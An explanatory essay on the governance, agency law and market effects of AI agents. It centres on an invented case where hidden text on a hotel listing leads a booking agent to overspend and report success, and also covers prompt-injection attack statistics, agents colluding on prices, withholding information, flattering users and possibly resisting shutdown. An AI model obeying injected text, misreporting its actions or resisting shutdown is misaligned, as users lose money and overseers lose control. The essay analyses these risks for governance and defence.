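# Governing AI agents through inclusivity, visibility and liability: the technical and legal infrastructure required

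## What are AI agents, and why were these three principles proposed for them?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that plans and acts toward a goal, using software tools, with limited human supervision. A chatbot answers a question with text and leaves a person to decide what to do with the answer, whereas an agent can also open web pages, fill in forms, write and run code, send messages and pay for things. In September 2026, Booking.com launched an agent called Lola that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants, as Dent reported in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026).

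Most current agents run on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), the law review article that proposed the principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability, describes what developers add to the model. Planning routines break a large task into smaller steps. Memory outside the model stores information the agent will need later. Tools connect it to other programs, so that it can query a search engine, read a company's files or make a payment with the user's credentials. An agent can do only what its tools allow, a range that *How are AI agents used?* (2026) calls its action space. How much it does without asking depends on how people have set it up. Two agents may have the same payment tool, for example, but only one may need a human to approve each purchase.

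No sharp line separates agents from other software. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) set working thresholds rather than choose among competing definitions. To qualify, a system had to make at least three tool calls on its own in pursuit of a general request, have write access to a computer and handle vague instructions. It also had to do most of its work independently, though it could still turn to the user for critical decisions. Mik (2025), in *AI Agents: Tools or … Actors?*, a review of Kolt's article for the journal Jotwell, asks when a tool becomes an actor, since the change would bring in a different legal regime. A threshold of three tool calls is good enough for compiling an index, but it would be an odd basis for a legal duty.

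Kolt notes that a chatbot can explain how to run an online phishing campaign, while an agent can run one. A person usually decides whether to act on a chatbot's output before it can cause damage, but when an agent acts, that person may be absent or find out only afterwards.

### A hotel booking that goes wrong

An invented case shows who is involved. Norvane is the developer, the company that builds the AI model and the agent software around it (in practice, different companies often build the two). Tessel Travel is the deployer, the business that runs the agent and offers it to customers. Dana is the user, the person who gives the agent its task. A third party is anyone else the agent affects. Here the third parties are the Quillon hotel and Roomquay, the booking site that lists it.

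Dana asks Tessel's agent for a good hotel in New York for three nights, at most $900 in total. The agent searches Roomquay and reads the Quillon's listing, which contains a passage in white letters on a white background that no human visitor would notice. An AI model would read it as a message that the traveller has lifted the spending limit and an order to book the best room at once, at the non-refundable rate. Tessel has put no fixed cap on what the agent can spend. The agent pays $2,400 with Dana's card and reports that it has found a well-reviewed hotel. Dana learns the price from the card statement, and the hotel refuses a refund. Hotel staff, a marketing firm or an intruder could have written the passage, and nobody has yet established which.

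Security specialists call this prompt injection, in which someone puts text into material that an agent will read and the agent treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text ordering the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. Older attacks on databases also passed off data as commands, and engineers found a reliable fix by making the database keep the two separate. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page as text, and uses all of it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advises designers to use ordinary, non-AI code to limit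 what the system can do. Following that advice, Tessel could have added a payment program that rejects any charge above $900, whatever the model requests.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with about 272,000 attempted attacks on 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. These rates don't predict how often a real booking would go wrong, because the attackers could read the agent's conversation beforehand, which real attackers rarely can, and newer models have since come out.

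### The principal-agent problem and the law of agency

The problem of delegating work to an agent is older than computers. A principal is the party on whose behalf an agent, human or artificial, acts, such as a lawyer's client or a salesman's employer. The agent usually has more information about the work than the principal does and may have different goals. The principal cannot watch everything without losing the time that delegation was meant to save. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The resulting agency costs include the losses when the agent fails to serve the principal's interests and the expense of the contracts and supervision that limit those losses.

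The same situation is also covered by the law of agency, which courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries built up case by case. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the US rules, agency arises when one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent consents. The agent is then a fiduciary, someone who must put the principal's interests first. According to the definitions in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), an agreement the agent makes binds the principal if the agent had authority to make it, or if the other side could reasonably think so. The second condition protects outsiders, who would otherwise hesitate to deal with agents.

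Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a case much like Dana's. A principal tells a human agent to send a document overnight for no more than $100, leaving the choice of courier to the agent. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded the authority given and owes the $50 difference. By the same rule, a human travel agent who paid $2,400 on Dana's instruction would owe her $1,500, but Tessel's agent is a program and owns nothing with which to repay her.

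### Four problems

Kolt uses the economics and law of agency to describe what computer scientists call the alignment problem, the difficulty of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people intended. He identifies four sources of trouble, all familiar from human agents.

One is information asymmetry, where the agent has facts the principal lacks. An employer cannot fully judge a candidate before hiring or their work afterwards, and the buyer of a general-purpose AI assistant is in much the same position. Human agents have a legal duty to pass on facts they know, or should know, the principal would want. Kolt points out that what an AI agent "knows" is still an open scientific question, and that models can withhold information and flatter their users. The price and the full text of the listing went through Tessel's system before the payment, but Dana saw neither.

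Authority concerns how much the agent may decide. Kolt's example is a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting from $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which platform, customers or marketing methods are acceptable. Human agents must interpret such instructions reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. Some researchers propose training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals so that they ask more often, though answering each question takes some of the effort the user hoped to save. Dana's request combined a vague term, "good", with a precise limit of $900. The failure involved the limit, so a better interpretation of "good" would not have prevented it.

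A human agent also owes the principal loyalty, and may not take a secret profit, help the other side of the deal or exploit the principal's confidential information. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, but the companies behind them clearly have their own interests. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopper who wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. The shopper has no way of knowing that the item was available for $25 less. Deployers can arrange this through standing instructions that the user never sees. Riedl and Desai note that OpenAI's published rules for its models, as of February 2025, ranked the platform's and the developer's instructions above the user's.

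Delegation, the last of the four, means giving an agent authority to act, and agents can pass that authority on. AutoGPT, an early AI agent, could create other agents to help with a task. A human agent may normally appoint a subagent only with some sign of the principal's consent, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached. Kolt thinks this rule might be adapted for AI agents, but it leaves open whether a subagent should report only to the AI agent that created it or also to the human at the top, and whether an AI agent may hire people. He does not expect agency law to answer these questions fully.

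### Why rewards, supervision and punishment work poorly

Principals can align human agents' interests with their own by offering a bonus or a share of the profits and penalizing failure. These incentives rely on self-interest. An AI agent pursues whatever goals its makers and users have set, so a bonus does not motivate it. Engineers could perhaps make it care about its own money, but Kolt, following the philosopher Matthew Oliver, objects that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. He adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, while human agents more often fail because they lack motivation. For example, a commission would not have helped Tessel's agent distinguish a hotel's listing from its customer's orders.

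AI agents are hard to supervise because of their speed and the volume of their work. A single AI system can deal with enormous numbers of people at once, and a user who checks every step gains little by delegating. The agent's workings are also opaque. Many agents write out their reasoning, but Kolt cautions that this text may not reflect what produced the decision. Most products show a history of the agent's steps, but Dziemian and colleagues observe that its length and complexity make it very hard for people to inspect. In most of their scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final reply gave no hint of it, much like the cheerful message that Dana received. A second AI system could monitor the first at the same speed, but it could fail in the same ways, and people who trust it may stop checking the agent's work. Monitoring also only detects problems, so a separate mechanism is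 needed to stop them.

Of the usual ways to control human agents, punishment works least well on AI agents. A principal can dismiss a human agent, sue, or complain to a licensing body, and the agent's reputation suffers. Switching off an AI agent may be costly for a business that depends on it, and Kolt also takes seriously the possibility that some agents could resist shutdown. Fines and prison would not obviously deter an agent that values neither money nor freedom, and making it value freedom so that prison could deter it would also give it a reason to resist being switched off.

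All of this concerns penalties aimed at the software. Companies care about money and reputation, and Kolt acknowledges an argument that AI producers may be highly sensitive to reputational harm and could train their systems accordingly. So his case is strongest against disciplining the agent itself, and it favors disciplining the people who build, run and use it. Riedl and Desai are more optimistic about online shopping, where credit limits, identity checks and chargebacks (a bank's reversal of a card payment) already catch many mistakes. These would only partly help Dana, because a credit limit above $2,400 would not stop the payment, and a chargeback would move the loss to the hotel without settling who should bear it.

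### Agency law as a guide

Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens", for its vocabulary and its experience with delegation. He does not claim that an AI agent is an agent in the legal sense, and he sets aside whether courts should apply agency law directly to software. Under the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent and is "at present" an instrument of the person who uses it. Scholars disagree about whether that should change. Kolt's caution makes sense in Dana's case, because applying the rule on exceeding authority literally would make a program responsible for a $1,500 bill.

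Mik doubts that even the vocabulary of loyalty and fiduciary duty fits, because it may only disguise badly specified goals, sloppy prompts or bad programming. This doubt is more convincing when a program malfunctions than in the case of the $450 purchase, where the instruction came from a company, which can owe duties. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) raises a different limitation, that such work relies heavily on common law and leaves out civil law (the code-based tradition of most of continental Europe), religious law and customary law.

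### Inclusivity, visibility and liability

Because the old remedies work poorly for AI agents, Kolt proposes three principles and argues that they require new technical and legal infrastructure. An earlier essay by Kolt (2025), in *Challenges in Governing AI Agents*, gives examples of the technical infrastructure: ways to verify that an agent acts for a particular person or organisation, protocols for communication between agents, and ways to reverse some of their actions. The legal infrastructure includes rules on when an agent's dealings bind its user and who is responsible for harm.

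Inclusivity means that agents should consider interests beyond those of the user they serve. A perfectly obedient agent can still hurt other people, for instance by using unfair price discrimination to make an online shop profitable, or by helping a user who intends harm. Kolt leaves open exactly whose interests should count.

Visibility means that the right people can learn who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. Tools for achieving it include agent identifiers, which show that an AI agent is acting and which one, and activity logs, which record the agent's inputs, outputs and actions. Kolt also discusses real-time surveillance of agents and wider access for outside auditors.

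Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. It compensates victims and gives companies and users a reason to take care, while fining a program can do neither. Kolt would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it.

Liability depends on visibility for evidence. Someone who sues must normally show what caused the loss, and Kolt notes that visibility is especially important for establishing causation. Dana would have to show that the hidden passage led to the payment, rather than an unclear request, a pricing error at Roomquay or an unrelated fault in Norvane's model. She has a chat and a card statement, but the useful evidence is the page as the agent read it that day, the log of its steps, the payment order, and a record that ties the agent to Tessel. If Tessel kept no log and someone has since removed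 the passage from the listing, each company can blame another, and Dana would lack the evidence she needs even under a well-drafted liability rule.

Norvane could have known that no model fully resists prompt injection. Tessel decided to let the agent pay without a cap, and Roomquay could have searched its listings for invisible text. Whoever wrote the passage knew what it was for. Dana was the least able to know of the risk, and she is also the least able to prove anything because the companies hold the records. She bears the extra $1,500 unless a contract or a rule of law moves the loss to someone else.

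## Whose interests should an agent serve besides its user's?

Researchers have usually treated alignment as the problem of making one AI system reliably pursue one person's goals, which they call single-single alignment. Kolt argues that solving this problem would not be enough, because it leaves out everyone else.

An obedient agent can serve a malicious user, and it can harm outsiders even when its instructions sound harmless. The agent running Kolt's online shop, for example, might buy products that seriously damage the environment. Users' interests can also conflict. Two of Tessel's customers may want the last room at the Quillon, or one company's agents may be on both sides of a negotiation. Companies that pay to build agents may also expect the agents to serve the companies' commercial interests to some degree, as in the deal with a seller that cost Riedl and Desai's imagined shopper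 $25.

Kolt adds that even one user's interests may be inconsistent or change over time, and that an agent could perhaps serve an abstract purpose instead of any particular person.

### What agency and trust law offer

Human agents often serve several people at once. A lawyer has many clients, and a company director may sit on several boards. In agency law, people who share an agent are coprincipals. If Dana and her sister hired one travel agent for a joint trip, the agent would owe duties to both, even if Dana wanted the cheapest room and her sister wanted the quietest.

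Trust law requires a trustee, who manages property for the benefit of others, to treat those beneficiaries impartially when their interests conflict. Suppose a fund pays an income to a widow for life and then passes to her children. Shares with high dividends favor the widow, while shares that are likely to grow favor the children. The trustee has to consider both, guided by the document that set up the trust. An AI agent with many users has no such document, so a duty of impartiality would require its developer to weigh everyone's interests without specifying how much weight to give each.

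Coprincipals can also consent to a conflict, which Dana and her sister could do in one phone call. Kolt considers getting consent highly impractical, if not impossible, for a popular AI system, because it must be informed and specific, and millions of people might have to give it. Tessel may learn of a conflict only when two customers want the same room, and either could refuse to consent. A general clause in the terms of service would reach every customer but wouldn't describe the particular conflict.

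These rules cover only the people an agent acts for. The Quillon is on the other side of Dana's deal, so a human travel agent would owe it no loyalty. Agency and trust law therefore help more with conflicts among users than with harm to third parties, who mostly rely on general rules such as those against fraud.

### Pluralistic alignment

Computer scientists use the term pluralistic alignment for the aim of building AI systems that can represent many people's values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of it. To see how they differ, suppose a traveller asks an AI model whether tourists should rent flats in a city that is short of housing.

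An Overton-pluralistic model replies with the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Someone has to decide where that range ends, and a poor decision can make a weak claim look as respectable as a strong one. An earlier system produced such replies by combining several models that each represented a community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to produce them on its own.

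A steerably pluralistic model answers from whatever perspective someone selects, such as a religious tradition or concern for the environment. Developers must decide which perspectives to allow, and broad labels can reduce people to stereotypes. It is also hard to tell from a model's answers alone whether it has adopted a perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how well models followed the decision policies of different organisations. In one field, models gave similarly accurate answers even though some followed the organisation's policy much more closely than others.

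A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of New Yorkers answered no to the traveller's question, the model would answer no 60% of the time. This is useful for trying out a survey before paying to run it. But the model would also repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and it is unclear which population a general product should match. Sorensen and colleagues present early evidence that standard alignment training makes models worse at matching a population's answers. Such training fits a model to average preferences and so treats disagreement as noise.

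All three definitions concern answers to questions, whereas an agent often has to take a single action, such as booking one hotel. Showing a range of options works if the user is there to choose. Matching a population would make no sense for payments, since an agent shouldn't exceed the budget in 5% of bookings just because 5% of people would. Steering suits agents best. However, if Dana can steer an agent entirely toward her own values, the result is single-single alignment again, and the developer would have to limit the steering to protect anyone else.

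### Why a vote may not settle the matter

A developer could try to combine everyone's preferences into one rule. Suppose Tessel wants a standing rule for what its agent does after finding a suitable room, and gives one vote each to Dana, the Quillon and itself. The options are to ask the customer first, book immediately at a refundable rate, or book immediately at a non-refundable rate.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
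|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Ask first | Refundable | Non-refundable |
| Quillon hotel | Non-refundable | Ask first | Refundable |
| Tessel Travel | Refundable | Non-refundable | Ask first |

Dana wants control over her money. The hotel wants bookings that guests cannot cancel, and would rather wait for a firm answer than hold a room for someone who may drop out. Tessel loses sales when customers have to confirm, and gets fewer complaints about refundable rooms.

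Dana and the hotel prefer asking first to refundable booking. Dana and Tessel prefer refundable booking to non-refundable booking. But the hotel and Tessel prefer non-refundable booking to asking first. So whichever rule Tessel adopts, two of the three voters would rather have a different one.

If Tessel holds the votes as a knockout, the order decides the winner. It can put non-refundable against asking first, which non-refundable wins, and then put non-refundable against refundable. Refundable, Tessel's first choice, wins that vote. Awarding two points for a first choice and one for a second gives every option three points. The result then depends on who votes, because refundable wins if the hotel is left out and asking first wins if Tessel is left out. Tessel could measure how much each party stands to lose, but it would then have to decide whether a dollar matters as much to the hotel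 as to Dana.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is a general problem. With three or more options, no method can always turn individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet a few modest conditions, such as that no one person dictates the result. But cycles like the one above arise only when people disagree in particular ways. If people mostly agree about how AI should behave, the choice of method matters much less.

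### What happened when researchers asked the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to help write the rules for a chatbot. The team came from the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in AI. They used Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written list of principles. The participants roughly matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region, but the researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

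Participants voted on short statements about how the AI should behave, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements. Software sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, while one with 99% and 40% scores about 0.40. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

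*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects minorities better than a simple majority vote would, because a statement needs support in both groups, but it doesn't protect a minority too small to form its own group. Most statements, however, had a clear majority for or against them, and participants largely agreed about how a chatbot should behave.

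The researchers trained one model on the public's list of principles and another on Anthropic's, with no other differences between them. About half the ideas in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test and was about as good at language and mathematics. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, that model explained why the landing was real, while the other declined to answer.

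The public's input therefore changed the model's behavior modestly. Oddly, the public's model matched US political opinion 2 to 3 percentage points less well across the whole spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give political opinions, in keeping with the public's wish for impartiality. They had no direct measure of how well the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated whether such models follow each one. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

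One of the statements they removed was "The AI should report illegal activity". They excluded it because a chatbot had no way to report anything. An agent with an email account can, so a similar exercise for agents would have to ask the public whether it should.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of whom lived in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the rules match participants' views,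 because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences and acknowledges that this probably affected how the model interpreted the rules.

OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposed amendments to the Model Spec and put them through internal review. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, without asking participants about the final proposals. The study did not test whether the adopted amendments changed how models behaved. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in public feedback of this kind.

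The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, records how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated their conversations with 21 language models. It links the ratings to information about each person, so researchers can study differences between people that an average would hide. Developers can use it to train and test models, but it has no effect on a model unless they do.

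The Collective Intelligence Project has since begun consulting the public regularly. It launched a series called Global Dialogues in February 2025, according to its *Democracy and AI* (2025). Agnew, its research director, writes that people from more than 70 countries take part every two months. In May 2026 it published a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries. The project also turns public views into tests for AI models, but the results affect a model only if its developer acts on them.

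In their experiments, Huang and colleagues and OpenAI both asked people about what a chatbot should write, but not about how an agent should spend a user's money or treat the business on the other side of a deal. OpenAI's participants also ranked replies without weighing trade-offs between principles, so their broad agreement with the Model Spec does not show that they would agree with one another when interests conflict.

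### Obeying the law as a minimum

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose the narrower requirement that an agent be loyal to its principal but refuse to break the law, even if the principal orders it to or a crime would be the easiest way to complete a lawful task. The proposal is mainly about future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer.

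O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this with what they call an AI henchman, which obeys the law only when doing so serves its principal. A henchman would still avoid many crimes, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. But it would have no selfish reason to betray its principal in exchange for a lighter sentence, and its owner might be able to erase its memory. Some customers would prefer a henchman, because every legal limit makes an agent less useful to someone who gains from breaking the law. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore don't expect market competition to eliminate henchmen.

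Human agents already work under this limit. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an analysis of the proposal, quotes its argument that agency law developed on the assumption that agents have their own duty to obey the law. An employee who commits fraud on a manager's orders is still guilty. Software has no legal duties, so O'Keefe and colleagues would have the law impose some on AI agents and require people to design agents that comply. They favor testing agents before deployment in government, where officials often have immunity from lawsuits and where an AI agent that follows every order would carry out unlawful ones that a human official may refuse.

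O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is a more legitimate guide for agents than ethics in a republic, because elected representatives make it. Legal rules also tend to be clearer than moral ones, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean. By contrast, the values that developers choose can look like the politics of their staff. In early 2024, critics accused Google of political bias after its attempt to make Gemini's images more varied led the image generator to produce racially diverse pictures when asked for German soldiers of 1943.

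Requiring agents to follow the law would address much of the misuse that concerns Kolt, but only some of the harm to third parties. If a marketing firm told its agent to plant the hidden passage in the Quillon's listing, the agent should refuse, provided it recognized the request as fraud. But it could still buy from a polluting supplier that operates legally, and much price discrimination is legal too. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* points out that some actions are harmless when a person takes them but damaging when AI agents take them at greater speed and scale. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a program.

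*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarizes further problems that scholars raised with the proposal. People dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, so an agent that allows no exceptions may be stricter than legislators intended. Designers would have to decide whether agents should follow the literal text of a law or its purpose. Some participants worried that giving duties to software would draw attention away from its developers. The discussion of an earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, offers an answer to the worry about strictness by making clear that AI systems need to follow only a defined set of laws, though someone would have to choose that set.

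### Would users trust an agent with divided loyalties?

An agent that considers other people's interests may be harder for its user to trust. *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) raises a related problem with law professor Jack Balkin's proposal that companies such as Facebook should owe their users duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. The directors of these companies already owe duties to shareholders, and what benefits users often costs shareholders money. Khan and Pozen argue that a company paid only by advertisers has little reason to put users first. They also doubt that users can consent to such a conflict, since surveys suggest that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users do not know it collects data to classify their interests.

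Tessel has the same conflict if hotels pay it commission, and duties to the hotel and the public would add to that conflict. These duties could also give deployers an excuse for disloyalty. A deployer whose agent bought the $450 item instead of the $425 one could claim that the purchase supported a smaller seller. The more interests an agent may lawfully consider, the harder it is for any one person to prove disloyalty.

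*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) agrees with Balkin. Directors must already comply with consumer and safety law even when breaking it would be more profitable, and a legal duty to users would limit them in the same way. Directors would still be tempted to break it for profit, so the duty would need enforcement. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* proposes a duty of loyalty for both developers and deployers, who would have to act in the user's best interests within the delegated task and without undisclosed conflicts of interest. The draft AI AGENT Act also includes a duty of loyalty to the user, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026).

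An agent can be loyal to its user even if there are limits on what it may do for them. Clients trust lawyers who may not lie to a court, and Dana loses nothing she was entitled to if her agent refuses to defraud a hotel. The objection is much stronger against an agent that balances interests case by case, for example by choosing a more expensive hotel because it treats its staff better. Such an agent could respect Dana's interests by telling her about both hotels, including how they treat their staff, and letting her decide.

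Some participants in the 2025 workshop favored a broader version, in which an AI system would owe fiduciary duties to many groups, possibly including the general public. They thought this would reflect an agent's real relationships better than a list of legal prohibitions. The broader version would also require the agent to settle conflicts like the one in Tessel's vote. Even a duty to one user is difficult to specify. The Loyal Agents Initiative's *Loyal Agent Evals*, which tested an agent on 47 selected scenarios, found a tension between following instructions faithfully and staying within the authority it was given.

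### Who chooses the values?

Another objection is that inclusivity gives more power to AI companies, because they decide what counts as the wider interest. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* discusses the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe the values and behavior it intends for its model Claude. Public consultation has left much of this power in place. Huang and colleagues wrote the first statements that participants saw and set the cut-off, and OpenAI selected the prompts and decided which amendments to accept. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt public proposals about rules that rank higher in the Model Spec, so the public has the least influence over the rules that users and other businesses cannot override.

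A company that makes its agents do whatever users ask is still choosing whose interests they serve, because obeying users also affects third parties. It can make this choice easier to examine by writing down the principles its agents follow. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than values a model has learned from hired workers' ratings. If agents followed the law, legislatures and courts would make part of the decision, although developers would still decide how their agents interpret the law.

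OpenAI has published the data from its study, so outsiders can compare what participants wanted with later versions of the Model Spec. They can see which requests the company turned down, but they cannot overrule its decisions.

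## Who gains and who loses when agents deal with each other?

An agent that obeys the law and follows its user's instructions can still leave someone worse off, because it will often bargain with other agents. Kolt raises the case of one company whose agents are on both sides of a negotiation. The company can't get the best deal for both, because a better price for the buyer is worse for the seller. If Norvane's model runs both Dana's travel agent and the Quillon's booking agent, Dana and the hotel may not know.

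Suppose Dana will pay up to $900 for her three nights, and the Quillon will accept anything above $600. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, so the two agents are negotiating how to split the $300 difference. At $620 Dana gets nearly all of it, and at $880 the hotel does. Neither price violates either agent's instructions, and Dana would have no obvious reason to complain about $880.

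Norvane might favor the hotel on purpose if hotels bring it more business than travelers do, which would be a clear conflict of interest. But the price could also end up at $880 because the hotel's agent is better at bargaining. People outside the deal may also lose, as happens when sellers' agents learn to avoid competing.

### Pricing agents that stop undercutting each other

Suppose the Quillon and a rival hotel across the street each let an agent set the nightly price. Each guest costs a hotel $100. Twenty travelers arrive every night and all choose the cheaper hotel, or split evenly if the prices match, so the Quillon's nightly profit depends on both prices.

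| | Rival charges $200 | Rival charges $170 |
|---|---|---|
| Quillon charges $200 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Quillon charges $170 | $1,400 | $700 |

If both hotels charge $200 and the Quillon cuts its price to $170, it earns an extra $400 that night. Once the rival matches the cut, each hotel earns $700 a night instead of $1,000. An agent whose goal is long-run profit will therefore leave the price at $200, and so will the rival's agent. Together the hotels make $600 a night more than they would at $170, because each of the twenty travelers pays $30 more.

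Economists call this tacit collusion. Managers who phoned each other to agree on $200 would be breaking US antitrust law, but the main rule against collusion requires an agreement, and these two agents never made one.

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or being instructed to cooperate. The algorithms set prices by trial and error in a simulated market. On a scale where 0% is the profit under competition and 100% is the profit under monopoly, pairs of algorithms usually ended up between 70% and 90%. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and then both gradually returned to the higher price. The effect weakened as the researchers added sellers, but it persisted with four. The algorithms also needed hundreds of thousands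 of training rounds, which would hardly be practical for a real business.

Language models don't need that practice. In a 2024 study, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents running on GPT-4, then a leading model, set prices. Two agents instructed to pursue long-run profit quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions greatly changed how far above it the prices were, and the agents' written plans mentioned the risk of a price war. A hotel manager could easily tell an agent to pursue long-run profit without intending to collude.

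Both experiments simulated a stable market with a few sellers. Real hotels face new competitors and changing demand, so the results show that agents can collude without being told to, but not how often they do in practice.

### A simulated market with hundreds of agents

In November 2025, Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated economy for testing agents. In its main experiments, 100 customer agents looked for goods and services among 300 business agents. The best models came close to the best possible result for customers when their search returned the right businesses. They did much worse as the number of options grew.

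The agents also tended to accept the first reasonable offer, so answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. A hotel in such a market would do better to pay for a faster agent than for better rooms. Customers and slower businesses with better offers would lose, even though nobody had given a dishonest instruction.

The models in that study are more than a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly. A simulation also can't show how much a bad match would matter to a real customer.

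### A real market run by one company's models

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a small market with real people and real goods that Anthropic ran in December 2025. The company recruited 69 employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of $100. Its model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions.

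The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in a Slack channel, with no human involvement. Because Anthropic's models represented everyone, this was very similar to Kolt's case in which one company is on both sides of a deal.

The researchers ran the market four times. In two runs everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants actually exchanged goods for only one run, in which everyone had Opus, and they didn't know which run it was until they had completed a survey. In that run the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

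When the two models competed, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Across items that sold at least twice in the four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average item cost about $20, so each difference was 12% or 13% of the average price. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same seller and buyer each time.

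Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in these estimates. The researchers assigned the models at random, but the agents chose which deals to make. If Opus was better at finding promising buyers, some of the price difference came from that and not from haggling. Opus also seemed about seven percentage points more likely to sell any given item, but chance might explain that difference.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference in this market, so a tougher instruction couldn't make up for a weaker model. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. Their items weren't significantly more likely to sell, and buyers who gave such instructions didn't pay less. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra found in 2025 that users' prompting strategies did affect performance, so the question is still open.

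In a 2025 study, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had already found that different models get very different deals for their users. They also found that some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable terms, as Tessel's agent did. Facing a stronger agent is therefore only one of the risks for a user with a weak one.

### Whether the losing side noticed

Participants saw the results of all four runs before they ranked them. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their run with Opus and 11 preferred their run with Haiku. If people had no preference between the models, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time. Fairness ratings for individual deals were almost identical, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides.

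Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model got worse deals and didn't seem to notice. The ranking covers only 28 people, too few to rule out that some of them did notice. The conclusion is still plausible, because the seller of the folding bike had no reason to think $38 was a bad price without knowing that a different agent had got $65 for it. These participants could look at other runs, but an ordinary customer would see only one price from one negotiation and have even less information to judge it by.

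The risk of losing customers puts less pressure on companies when customers can't tell that they got a bad deal. If Dana doesn't know that her agent pays 12% too much, she won't switch to a better one, and the company that runs it has less reason to improve it. A log of the negotiation would show her what the agents offered each other, but to find out what a stronger agent would have paid, someone would have to rerun the negotiation with another model, as Anthropic did.

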